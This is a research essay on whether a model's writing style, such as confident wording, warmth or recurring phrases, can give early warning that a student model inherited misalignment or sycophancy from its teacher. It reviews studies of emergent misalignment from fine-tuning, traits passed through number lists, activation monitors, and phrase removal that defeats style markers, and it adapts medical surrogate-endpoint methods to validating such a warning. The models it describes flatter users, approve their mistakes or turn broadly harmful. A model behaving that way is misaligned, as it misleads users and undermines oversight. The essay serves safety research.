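### Certainty in bad medical advice

A confident tone may have a closer connection to harm. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, studied a Llama model that had become broadly misaligned after training on fluent but incorrect answers to medical questions. They wanted to know which words in those answers had taught it the most. For each word they calculated

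score = log *p*(word after the harmful training) − log *p*(word before it),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the word at that point in the answer. A high score means that training made the word much more likely there.

The top 5 percent of tokens accounted for 32 percent of the total positive score. Medical vocabulary was rare among the highest-scoring tokens, but words expressing assurance or generality, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "usually", were about 2.4 times as prominent there as in the answers overall. Training seemed to strengthen the tone of unwarranted certainty more than the medical terms.

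Rare words can score highly because training has more room to raise their probability. Masud and Parvez therefore sorted tokens into five groups by how predictable they had been before training, and looked for certainty words within each group. In Llama, these words were still over-represented in all five groups, typically by a factor of 1.86. In a Qwen model, the factor fell to 1.10, and then to 0.77 after a further correction for changes that affected whole answers, so the certainty pattern in Qwen was largely due to rarity.

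Next, they trained new, smaller students on the same medical answers. They masked the 40 percent of tokens with the highest scores, so the students could read those tokens but did not learn to produce them. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to eight questions unrelated to medicine.

| What the student learned from | Llama student (%) | Qwen student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No bad advice | 0.0 | 0.0 |
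| Every token | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| All but a random 40 percent | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| All but the highest-scoring 40 percent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The mask that produced the large drop, from 8.6 to 0.4 percent, removed far more than tone. Certainty words made up only about 5 percent of the text, so most of the masked tokens were something else, and no student was trained with only the certainty words masked. By design, the mask also covered the tokens that carried most of what there was to learn, while the random mask removed the same number of tokens but much less of that content. A student that learns less from bad advice will probably be less misaligned, whatever the missing tokens have in common.

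One result fits the view that confident delivery matters more than subject matter. Compared with the random mask, the targeted mask raised the Llama student's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) 3.7-fold on certainty words but only 1.3-fold on medical words. The student had learned the medical vocabulary of the bad advice almost as well as the control student had, without becoming broadly misaligned. Some of the difference in perplexity is automatic, though, because a student predicts masked words badly.

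The students were also small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and each result comes from one training run and one automated judge. With only eight questions, the 95 percent interval around the 8.6 percent figure runs from 3.0 to 14.9 percent. Masud and Parvez did not count certainty words in the students' answers to those questions, so it is unknown whether an observer could have identified the misaligned students by their tone. Such a count would need a better word list, because their list includes ordinary words such as "no", "can" and "very".

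### Old bird names and unpopular tastes

Training a model on distinctive vocabulary can be enough to change its persona. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Betley and colleagues on "weird generalization", in which training on outdated bird names led a model to take on a nineteenth-century persona. A word counter could easily detect such names, and someone who noticed an assistant using them would have been right to ask what else had changed. This is one of the clearest cases in favour of using style as a proxy for values and persona.

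However, a persona can be shallower than it sounds. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained models to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. A probe measured whether the models internally represented false claims from each figure's era as true, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but its score for these false claims rose by only 0.05. It defended the claims 14 percent of the time when challenged.

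The same researchers also tested a model with emergent misalignment. Its probe score for false claims about historical evil, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28, and it defended false claims 56 percent of the time. The two models faced different statements, so the comparison is rough. Models given a more thorough kind of character training scored between the two on the probe but defended the period's beliefs 62 percent of the time. A successor that talks like a Victorian may therefore hold to Victorian beliefs or drop them at the first objection, depending on how it learned to talk that way.

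Training a model to express harmless opinions may also lead it to express harmful ones. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that misaligned models tend to express unpopular tastes in music, art and atmosphere, and tested whether training a model on unpopular tastes would make it misaligned. In the training data, a user asks an open question about taste and the model names something most people dislike. Claude 4 Sonnet helped write the data, and its instructions never mentioned harm. After training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 15.9 percent of the standard test questions.

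Training on popular tastes, expressed just as strongly, produced notably less misalignment. Unpopular tastes still produced misalignment when they were mildly worded and carefully explained, and the same kind of data also produced it in a Qwen model. The strong tone therefore doesn't seem to have been the cause. A taste is also a trait rather than a feature of wording, so the experiment shows that training on a harmless trait can also produce a harmful one. This supports the proxy only loosely, in that a reader would notice the harmless trait first.

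Gupta and colleagues, who got the 5.88 percent rate by repeating this experiment on a smaller Llama model, doubt that the taste itself matters much. Training on harmless but odd texts about excrement gave a rate of 4.52 percent. They suggest that any unusual fine-tuning may weaken a model's safeguards a little, and that studies should subtract this background effect before looking for a special cause. They also criticise the usual tests for using too few questions, roughly 50 in many studies and sometimes fewer than ten, and for using judge prompts with leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful". The popular-taste control addresses only part of the objection, because popular tastes are also closer to what a model would have written anyway.

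One reader of Woodruff's note asked whether the answers were evil or just unpopular, and suggested questions on which the two differ, such as whether to follow one's passion when choosing a career. Claude had called that popular advice overrated, so a merely contrary model should agree with Claude, while a harmful one might endorse the advice. Another reader replied that some standard questions ask for practical help, where a dangerous answer is harmful whether or not it is popular. Woodruff probably found a real effect in GPT-4.1, but the 15.9 percent rate may include answers that are only odd.

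### Three explanations

A tone may come with a trait because it is part of the trait. For example, a model is overconfident if it tells a patient that a missed dose is "completely safe" without knowing whether it is. Validating language is similarly close to agreement. If the tone is part of the trait, a student that learns the tone has learned some of the trait, whichever teacher it came from.

A tone may instead be evidence about which character is speaking. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many kinds of character, and later training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. Training on a phrase should then favour the characters most likely to use it. For a choice between an accommodating speaker and a frank one, Bayes' rule gives

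odds after the phrase = odds before × *P*(phrase | accommodating) ÷ *P*(phrase | frank).

If accommodating speakers use a reassuring phrase twice as often as frank ones, one such phrase doubles the odds that the speaker is accommodating, and five independent phrases multiply the odds by 32. Writing in German doesn't change the odds if both kinds of speaker are equally likely to do it.

Third, one reward may have produced both the tone and the trait. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers may unintentionally prefer warmth to correctness. Training on their ratings would then make a model both warmer and more willing to agree. The two habits need not have anything else in common. The reward that favoured goblins in OpenAI's Nerdy personality is a similar case.

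The explanations make different predictions about when style will track values.

| | Tone is part of the trait | Tone points to a character | One reward produced both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style should track the trait | wherever the tone expresses it | where people who write that way tend to have the trait | in models that the reward has shaped, or that learned from their text |
| The link should break | only if the tone goes too | if the data pair the tone with opposite conduct | if the reward changes to favour only one |
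| What else should arrive | little | the character's other traits | anything else the reward favours |

### Testing the explanations

In the medical results, overconfidence explains why the model gives bad advice with such assurance, but not why students trained on that advice gave harmful answers on subjects outside medicine. In the warmth study, the closeness of validation and agreement better explains why the models accepted false beliefs than why they made extra errors when the user had stated no belief. Cheung and Yang changed warmth and willingness to help with harmful requests in opposite directions, so warmth is not part of that willingness.

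The character explanation fits more of the cases. A nineteenth-century writer is much more likely than a modern one to use outdated bird names, and a taste for things most people dislike may suggest someone who enjoys flouting norms. The explanation also fits Cheung and Yang's result, because their data contained a speaker who stayed warm without giving in. Masud and Parvez cite a similar case, in which the same insecure code caused much less broad misalignment when the training data presented it as teaching material, so that its writer no longer seemed careless or malicious.

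Models' internal activations also provide evidence. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a tool that separates these activations into individual features. Training on subtly harmful advice strengthened features linked to mockery, manipulation and "uncensored" personas, and weakened those linked to refusals and empathetic language. When the researchers amplified a single persona feature in one Gemma model, 62 percent of its answers became misaligned, and its answers took on the cynical voice of a self-proclaimed harmful assistant. Tone and conduct changed together, as they would if both belonged to a character. Amplifying randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment.

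These results make warmth harder to use as a marker. In the first study, more warmth came with more agreement with users, whereas in this one, emergent misalignment came with weaker features for empathetic language. A developer would have to choose which trait to look for before knowing whether a rise or a fall in warmth was worrying.

A character should also keep its traits when the subject changes. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and tested them on others. They found that the rates usually followed

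*z*(rate on other subjects) ≈ *α* + *β* *z*(rate on the training subject),

where *z* is again a rate's position on the normal bell curve, and *α* and *β* are constants for a given pair of subjects. If *α* were −1 and *β* were 0.5, a model that gave unsafe answers half the time on the training subject would give them 16 percent of the time on the other, and at 84 percent on the first it would reach 31 percent on the second. Sycophancy spread almost completely, with nearly equal rates on both subjects.

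The line stayed much the same across most of the models and common training settings, and no one has shown so regular a relationship between a tone and a trait. It did vary somewhat. For unsafe answers, training only three early layers gave a *β* of 0.63 from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, while training only the last three gave 0.37. Both measurements were also of the trait itself, not of tone. A successor that gives in to users about tax law will probably give in to them about medicine, and we can predict that without counting its phrases.

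The main weakness of the character explanation is that almost any odd result can be attributed after the fact to some character who might have written the data. Vetter and colleagues also found that human-written web documents about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but model-written question-and-answer pairs based on the same material did. An advocate could reply that a document about a villain doesn't make the assistant the villain, but the researchers leave open whether the answer format or the model's phrasing mattered.

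Readers of Woodruff's note proposed tests of the character explanation. One was to have the model admit its unpopular tastes with embarrassment, which suggests an honest person with odd tastes more than a provocateur. Another was to have it praise gloomy metal music on a forum where everyone likes such music, so that the same taste no longer looks like defiance. If misalignment stayed just as high in both cases, the explanation would be much less convincing.

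The reward explanation is the hardest to test on these cases, because none of the main experiments used a reward. In the warmth study, the models learned to imitate warm answers. But all five had already been trained as assistants, which may have linked warmth with agreement. Asking three of the original models to be warm, with no further training, produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy. This suggests that some of the link existed before the warmth training, though it could equally have come from human conversations in the pretraining data. Repeating the study on base models that have never had preference training would help to separate the effect of reward from that of pretraining data.

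A link between tone and stance that reward training created can also pass to a student model that never received the reward. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be both polite and cautious. The early models that imitated it gave less toxic answers as they took on its style, and they may have picked up both habits from its text. A student of another company's model could have the same style but behave differently.

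A wording habit and a trait that arise in the same setting may not spread equally far. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught one set of models to mention goblins and another to praise users for their correct solutions, then checked whether the second set also approved incorrect ones. They measured how much more common each behaviour was under the system prompt used in training than under other prompts. When the training prompt was playful, the difference was 62 percentage points for mentioning goblins and 26 for approving incorrect solutions. When they first trained the model to respond under the playful prompt as it would without one, the differences fell to 51 and 6 points.

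A small difference can also mean that a behaviour is weak everywhere, so these figures do not fully measure spread. If they do reflect spread, the goblins appeared mostly under the playful prompt, while the flattery appeared almost everywhere. A developer who looked for goblins in ordinary conversations would then have found few, even though the model had learned to approve users' mistakes in almost all of its conversations.

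## What validation would justify an early warning

Suppose the developer in the running example wants to adopt a rule of testing a successor for flattery before release whenever it starts overusing "quiet resolve". The warmth experiments suggest that such a rule can work for some ways of writing, but the experiments with German and rhyme suggest that it can fail for others. To trust the rule for this phrase, the developer needs evidence from many training runs that use of the phrase and flattery rise together. Medicine and psychology have established methods for deciding when one measurement can stand in for another, and developers could adapt them to models.

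### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A drug trial can take many years if researchers wait to see which patients live longer, so many trials measure a surrogate endpoint, which changes sooner and should predict the outcome that patients care about. *Evaluation of Minimal Residual Disease as a Surrogate for Progression-Free Survival* (2026) explains that when US regulators gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for a type of breast cancer, the surrogate was how long patients lived without their disease getting worse, and the true endpoint was how long they lived.

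The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review it along with later methods. Its central requirement is that the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment. In simplified form, with *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the true endpoint,

*P*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *S*).

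Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the doctor's prediction of the true endpoint. In practice, according to *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, researchers check four conditions. The treatment must affect the true endpoint, it must affect the surrogate, the two endpoints must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the true endpoint must stop being statistically significant after adjustment for the surrogate. A small study can meet the last condition by chance, because few effects reach significance in a small sample.

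For models, the treatment is the choice of teacher, the surrogate is the marker's increase in the student, and the true endpoint is the student's trait. If the surrogate is valid, two students that overuse "quiet resolve" equally should be equally likely to flatter users, whichever teacher each had. An ordinary phrase would probably fail this test, because the two teachers in *Imprinting* were versions of one model and still produced students with very different attitudes to harm.

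Few medical surrogates meet these criteria either. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and the reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria "of limited usefulness in practice". A marker that captures only part of a teacher's influence could still help a developer decide which models to test.

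Later methods therefore estimate how good a surrogate is, using data from many trials. Patients with better surrogate results may live longer, but it is a separate question whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also extend life more. Only an association across trials supports using the surrogate in a new trial. Stijven and Gilbert (2025), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*, call this approach the gold standard. In one version that Weir and Taylor describe, each trial supplies a single point:

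effect on true endpoint = *a* + *b* × (effect on surrogate) + error.

For a good surrogate, *a* is zero and *b* is not. For a perfect one, the error is also zero.

For models, a training run corresponds to a trial and a single answer to a patient. A developer might find that a student's answers containing "quiet resolve" are more flattering than its other answers. Even with 10,000 answers, this finding would describe only one student. The rule needs an association across runs, where each run contributes one change in the marker and one change in the trait, both measured against a matched control. If *a* is above zero, the trait rises even when the marker doesn't, so the developer should expect the warning to miss some cases.

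A real association can still be too loose to use. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict any effect on the true endpoint. Suppose, hypothetically, that *a* is zero, that every 10 extra uses of "quiet resolve" per 1,000 answers predict a 2-point rise in flattery, and that the error has a standard deviation of 5 points. Even if the developer knows the line exactly, the 95 percent prediction interval excludes zero only when

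0.2 × (extra uses) > 1.96 × 5,

which means 49 extra uses per 1,000 answers. A rise of 20 would be too small to support a prediction.

Germany's health technology agency, IQWiG, sets cut-offs for *R*², the share of the variation in one effect that the other accounts for. It considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95 percent interval for *R*² is at least 0.72, and rejects it at 0.49 or below. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but using the lower end of the interval penalises small studies, and the same approach would be sensible for style markers.

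Weir and Taylor also rank the kinds of evidence for a surrogate. Biological plausibility is the weakest, correlation among patients is stronger, and randomised trials in which treatments changed both the surrogate and the outcome are the strongest. Trials of a different class of treatment may not count as top-level evidence. Most arguments from a model's style to its values rest on plausibility. The warmth experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed the tone and measured the effect on accuracy, but they used supervised fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about preference training.

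Medicine also shows the risk of skipping this validation. Some drugs that regulators licensed on the basis of surrogates later turned out to increase mortality. A surrogate can mislead because it lies on only one of several causal pathways, or because the drug has effects outside the disease process. Yet 61 percent of the US cancer approvals in one survey relied on surrogates with no documented correlation with mortality. Models also have a pathway outside writing style, since lists of numbers can carry a trait without any prose.

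### Traits and methods in psychology

Psychologists have a problem closer to the developer's, because nobody can observe honesty or anxiety directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that its scores reflect the concept it is meant to measure. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations in one table. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree. Scores for different traits should agree much less, even when the method is the same, or the method itself may be producing the correlation.

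A table of this kind for models might cover flattery and recklessness, each measured by a judge's ratings, multiple-choice questions and an agent's use of its tools. Suppose the phrase "quiet resolve" has a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's ratings of both traits, but none with the multiple-choice answers or the agent's actions. The phrase would then predict how the judge reacts to a model's prose, and the developer would have learned nothing about flattery. If the phrase predicted flattery on all three measures and recklessness on none, the case for using it as a warning of flattery would be strong.

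The grading method can greatly change the measured rate of unsafe answers. Mukherjee and colleagues applied two grading procedures to the same 547,156 answers to medical and do-it-yourself questions. The first classified 25.4 percent as unsafe and the second 4.3 percent, and the first was stricter in nearly all the disagreements. Reassuringly, the relation between behaviour on one subject and on another looked similar under both procedures. But an alarm threshold such as "more than 10 percent unsafe answers" would mean quite different things depending on the grader.

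Noise in the trait test can also make a good marker look weak. If the test's reliability (roughly, its correlation with a repeat of itself) is 0.64 and the observed correlation with the marker is 0.4, the correlation with the underlying trait is about

0.4 ÷ √0.64 = 0.5.

The developer should correct for noise in the trait test but not in the marker, because in practice the rule will use the marker with its noise. Psychologists often correct for noise in both measurements.

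### A study of training runs

The main study would use four versions of one teacher: one with a distinctive style, one with a tendency to flatter, one with both and one with neither. All four would write on the same topics, and students with the same starting weights would learn from each. If students of the style-only teacher flatter more than students of the teacher with neither, then learning the style contributes to flattery. If students of the flattery-only teacher start using the phrase "quiet resolve", then learning to flatter produces the style marker.

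Crossing style and flattery among the four teachers can explain why a link between them exists, but it can't show how far to rely on that link. The researchers made the two independent, whereas a marker's sensitivity and specificity depend on how often style and flattery occur together in ordinary teachers. Measuring that would require a second stage that uses released, unaltered models as teachers and collects their text the way developers do.

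Testing the four teachers across three model families, four training methods (for example, further pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and on-policy distillation) and three random seeds would take 144 runs for one style and one trait. Following each lineage for three generations would triple that. Using small models would reduce the compute needed. Some students should also learn from worksheets or bare option labels, since traits can pass through both. The researchers should also vary seemingly minor features of the training text, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to them.

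Researchers would need to choose the markers and the alarm threshold before training any student. Testing 5,000 phrases at a 1 percent significance level would flag about 50 by chance, and some of those would seem plausible in hindsight. Countable phrases are safer markers than impressions of tone, because the editors in Shaib and colleagues' study agreed poorly about tone. Several weak markers could also work better together. Stijven and Gilbert study a "surrogate index", which combines many early measurements into one prediction of the true outcome, and show that under certain conditions no other single-number summary does better. Researchers would fit such an index on one set of runs and test it on another.

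To measure the trait, researchers should record choices that don't depend on the student's wording, such as which of two letters the student picks or whether an agent deletes a file. Domingues and colleagues add that a change should count as misalignment only if it isn't just a loss of capability. Researchers also need to define "inherited". In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem when they tried to predict from training data whether fine-tuning would make a model misbehave. With 200 paired questions, even a trivial shift could be statistically significant, so they counted a failure only if the shift was also larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning caused in the same model. A study of inheritance could set its minimum shift by measuring the drift in students of a control teacher.

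### Does style add anything?

The developer in the running example already knows who wrote the stories. Prentice's criterion asks whether the teacher's identity still matters once the marker is known. For this developer the reverse question is more practical, and a regression can answer it:

log odds(student flatters) = *a* + *b* × (teacher's flattery) + *c* × (marker's rise).

If the last term doesn't improve predictions for new runs, the developer should test the teacher for flattery and ignore the phrase. The phrase would then be useful only to people who don't know where the data came from.

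Style could still show how much a student learned from its teacher. If two successors train on the same stories at different learning rates, the one that picks up more of the phrase might also pick up more of the flattery. This is the most testable form of premise 3. A single value of *c* probably won't fit every training method, because the method affects how much of a trait is passed on.

The marker should also cross its threshold before the trait does. To check this, the researchers would need to save many checkpoints from each run and record when each crossing happens. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues ran this kind of test with activations instead of style. Before training, they found directions in a model's activations for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking. Every ten training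 steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts, measured how far the model had moved along each direction, and used the seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers. Their monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6 percent.

On new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8 percent of the checkpoints whose real rate exceeded 6 percent and flagged 2.0 percent of the others. It raised the alarm no later than the behavioural test in 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous. These are excellent results, but the 468 checkpoints came from only 36 runs, with four models and three datasets. The 20 runs may also include some in which the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour, which would save running a behavioural test but give no advance notice.

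### Calibrating on models left out

Mukherjee and colleagues found a straight-line relation between a model's behaviour on one subject and its behaviour on another, which is a good example of how to calibrate a warning. For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in their main figure, a single line fitted to all five models described the data very well, with an *R*² of about 0.9 or more. But a developer needs predictions for a model that wasn't used to fit the line.

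They therefore left out all the runs from one model, fitted the line to the other four, and used it to predict the missing model's rates on the second subject from its rates on the first. They scored the predictions by

*R*² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² ÷ Σ(actual − average)²,

where the average is over the left-out runs and all the rates are converted to positions on the normal curve. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than knowing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

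| Left out of the fitting | Unsafe advice, median *R*² | Sycophancy, median *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| One model family | 0.65 | 0.92 |

When one model was left out, *R*² was negative in seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice and none of the 40 for sycophancy, yet the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. *R*² depends on how much the left-out rates vary as well as on the size of the error, so it can be very low when the rates vary little. In the worst case, with OLMo 3, *R*² was −6.81 although the error was 14.3 points. A study of style markers should report both *R*² and the error.

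This line links two measurements of behaviour and does not involve style. To support the rule about "quiet resolve", researchers would have to put the marker's rise on the horizontal axis and repeat the procedure, including the left-out families. Matching the 10-point error of a direct measurement of the same trait would be a very good result for a marker.

The calibration might also stop working when the model changes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much a detail in a persona prompt, such as tolerance for risk, shifted a model's answers, and how training changed those effects. In some models, the pattern of changes predicted answers to new questions. But when they used one model's pattern to make predictions for another, adjusting only its overall strength, it did worse in 40 of 42 cases than assuming that training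 had scaled every effect equally. Rewording the prompts also made a reused pattern less useful than a newly fitted one. A marker that worked for one generation of models would therefore need at least a small new study for the next.

### What an alarm would mean

Even a well-validated marker can produce mostly false alarms if inheritance is rare. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 1,000 training runs, and 5 percent of them produce a student with an inherited tendency to flatter. The marker has a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 80 percent.

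| Hypothetical runs | Trait inherited | Trait not inherited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| No alarm | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 220 alarms are true, or 13.6 percent. Without an alarm, the risk falls from 5 percent to 2.6 percent (20 in 780). The marker is informative, since testing the 220 flagged runs finds 30 affected students and testing 220 runs at random would find about 11. But testing only the flagged runs leaves the other 20 affected students undetected.

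If the trait passes invisibly, for instance through arithmetic worksheets, the marker rises in affected runs only as often as in harmless ones, 20 percent of the time. Of the 200 alarms, 10 are true, or 5 percent, and 40 of the 800 runs without an alarm are misses, also 5 percent. Because the two shares are equal, the developer learns nothing from the marker. If half of the inherited cases pass invisibly, sensitivity is 40 percent and 9.5 percent of alarms are true. The developer can't tell from the alarms which of these situations applies.

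The marker's value also depends on how much a proper test costs. Let *C* be the cost of testing a model and *L* the loss the developer avoids by catching an affected one. Testing is worthwhile if the chance that the model is affected exceeds *C* ÷ *L*. With the original rates, the marker changes the decision only when *C* ÷ *L* is between 2.6 and 13.6 percent. The developer should test every model below that range and none above it. Testing every model is usually right for a serious trait in a commercial model. The marker is more useful to someone who has thousands of small models and can test only a few.

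These percentages also depend on how common the failure is. Fine-tuning produced it in about 22 percent of Chen and colleagues' test cases, many of which used data designed to cause a failure. At that rate, 46 percent of the same hypothetical marker's alarms would be correct, but 12 percent of the cases without an alarm would still have the failure. A validation study with many deliberately corrupted teachers would therefore overstate how reliable alarms are in ordinary development.

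### When developers remove the marker

All of this assumes that nobody interferes with the marker. Developers have good reason to remove repetitive phrases, because readers dislike them, and the tools for removing them work well. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stories with human writing and listed the most overused expressions. Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do, and "heart hammered ribs" (with the small words left out) about 1,200 times as often.

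One of their tools works while the model writes. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to its first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The other tool changes the model itself. From a story that has reached the words "Once upon a time, Princess", the model learns to rank "Madelyne" or "Nadia" above "Elara". The training penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens:

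penalty = average of (new score − original score)².

This method is designed to change the model's word choices and as little else as possible. With lists of 2,000 to 8,000 banned patterns, it removed 83 to 92 percent of their occurrences in Gemma's output. Gemma's math score stayed between 87.6 and 88.9 percent, compared with 88.8 percent before, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell by at most about 3 points.

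Paech and colleagues did not test whether values changed, but their method leaves nearly everything except the targeted phrases alone, so there is no reason to expect it to remove a tendency to flatter. If a successor uses "quiet resolve" ten times as often as comparable models do, removing 90 percent of the occurrences brings it back to the normal rate, and the warning does not trigger, whatever else the successor inherited. Filtering the phrase out of the stories before training or using a reward that penalises it has much the same effect. After any of these interventions, sensitivity measured on unaltered models no longer applies.

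A developer who wants both clean prose and a warning could count the markers before removing them. The tool that works during writing makes this easier because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the developer can switch it off and measure the original habits. However, it reduces output speed by 69 to 96 percent with long lists. The developer could also keep some markers secret from the people who edit the training data. This would work only for phrases that readers don't complain about, and a general effort to make the prose less repetitive might remove those too.

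### Looking inside the model and reading the data

Activations might reveal a trait that wording doesn't. A persona vector is the direction that separates a model's activations on answers that show a trait from those on answers that don't. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to screen data with one. For each training example, the developer compares the activations it produces with those of the base model's own response, and measures the difference along the vector:

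score = (*h* for training example − *h* for model's own response) · *v*,

where *h* stands for the activations and *v* is the persona vector, scaled to length one. Examples with high scores are likely to push the model towards the trait, including some that ordinary content filters miss. The developer can run this check before training and needs no list of phrases, but does have to name the trait in advance. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with estimates of each example's influence on training, and aims for greater accuracy than either gives alone.

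Screening might catch subliminal data. Blank and colleagues found that a single direction carried a preference for cats through computer code as well as number lists, even after filters had removed every visible reference to cats. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* suggests ranking examples along that direction but tests only gradient-based methods, with uneven results. For a Qwen student that learned to like dogs, the top-ranked tenth of the tokens had the same effect as the full dataset. The ranking worked less well for elephants, and ranking whole number lists in OLMo 3 was nearly useless for every animal except dogs.

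The reliability of activation methods also depends on how the student is trained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which low-rank training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model towards a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. In another of their experiments, pushing a model away from that persona during full fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24 to 51 percent, although each condition had only one run. A developer who monitored only movement towards that persona could have been badly misled. Nghiem and colleagues also warn that their monitor may need recalibration when the architecture or training method changes.

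Even with those cautions, the activation monitor performs far better than any style marker with published results. If its error rates held for whole runs in the hypothetical example, it would raise about 68 alarms, of which 49 would be true, and miss one of the 50 affected students. But its test datasets contained openly bad advice, so it may not be as accurate on worksheets.

A developer can also ask a model to read the training data. Chen and colleagues had one model inspect each dataset and rate how strongly and broadly it would push a student towards misbehaviour. They then made forecasts with a simple statistical formula that combined those ratings with how common each failure was and how the student had behaved before training. On stronger models and new datasets, the forecasts reached 69.7 percent accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of failures and non-failures. The hypothetical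 style marker, at 60 and 80 percent, would score 70 percent on such a sample. The example therefore assumes that the phrase predicts about as well as their best forecasting method, which is a generous assumption for a marker measured by counting words. When the researchers used the forecasts to filter a real dataset, the resulting models did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in long conversations was unclear.

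Validating any of these methods requires direct trait tests, and some of those are cheap. Chen and colleagues tested for each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, sampled 20 times each, for a total of 4,000 very short answers. That costs little more than collecting enough prose to count a rare phrase. Multiple-choice answers may not predict what an agent does over a long task, however. Testing that is more expensive, so a cheap warning could save money there. It would be sensible to run the short trait test on every successor and use style, at most, to help decide which successors get the expensive tests first.

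### What each use requires

To test whether a marker shows where training data came from, a study has to include students of many other teachers, especially teachers closely related to the suspected one, and cases in which the true teacher isn't among the candidates. SCOUT's tests came close to this. A company that plans to accuse a competitor needs a very low rate of false matches, and it should measure that rate on models built by other organisations.

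A marker that prompts further tests has to meet more conditions, all achievable. It should be more common in affected students than in unaffected ones, in model families that weren't used to choose it. If the developer knows which model was the teacher, the marker should also improve on predictions from the teacher's own test results. It has to become more common early enough to save time or money, and it must not have been trained away. The developer should then write down which trait the marker refers to, what follow-up test it triggers and when the calibration expires. Warmth is the best current candidate, as a reason to test whether a model agrees with users' mistakes. There is no such evidence yet for "quiet resolve".

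An all-clear needs far more data. If a marker missed 1 percent of inherited cases, a study of 300 affected students would have about a 5 percent chance of finding no misses, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. To be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below 1 percent, the developer would need roughly 300 affected students with no misses for each trait that matters. Those students would have to include some that learned from number lists, option labels and a judge's scores. A check for the teacher's phrases would miss traits passed in those ways, so it would fail long before the count reached 300.
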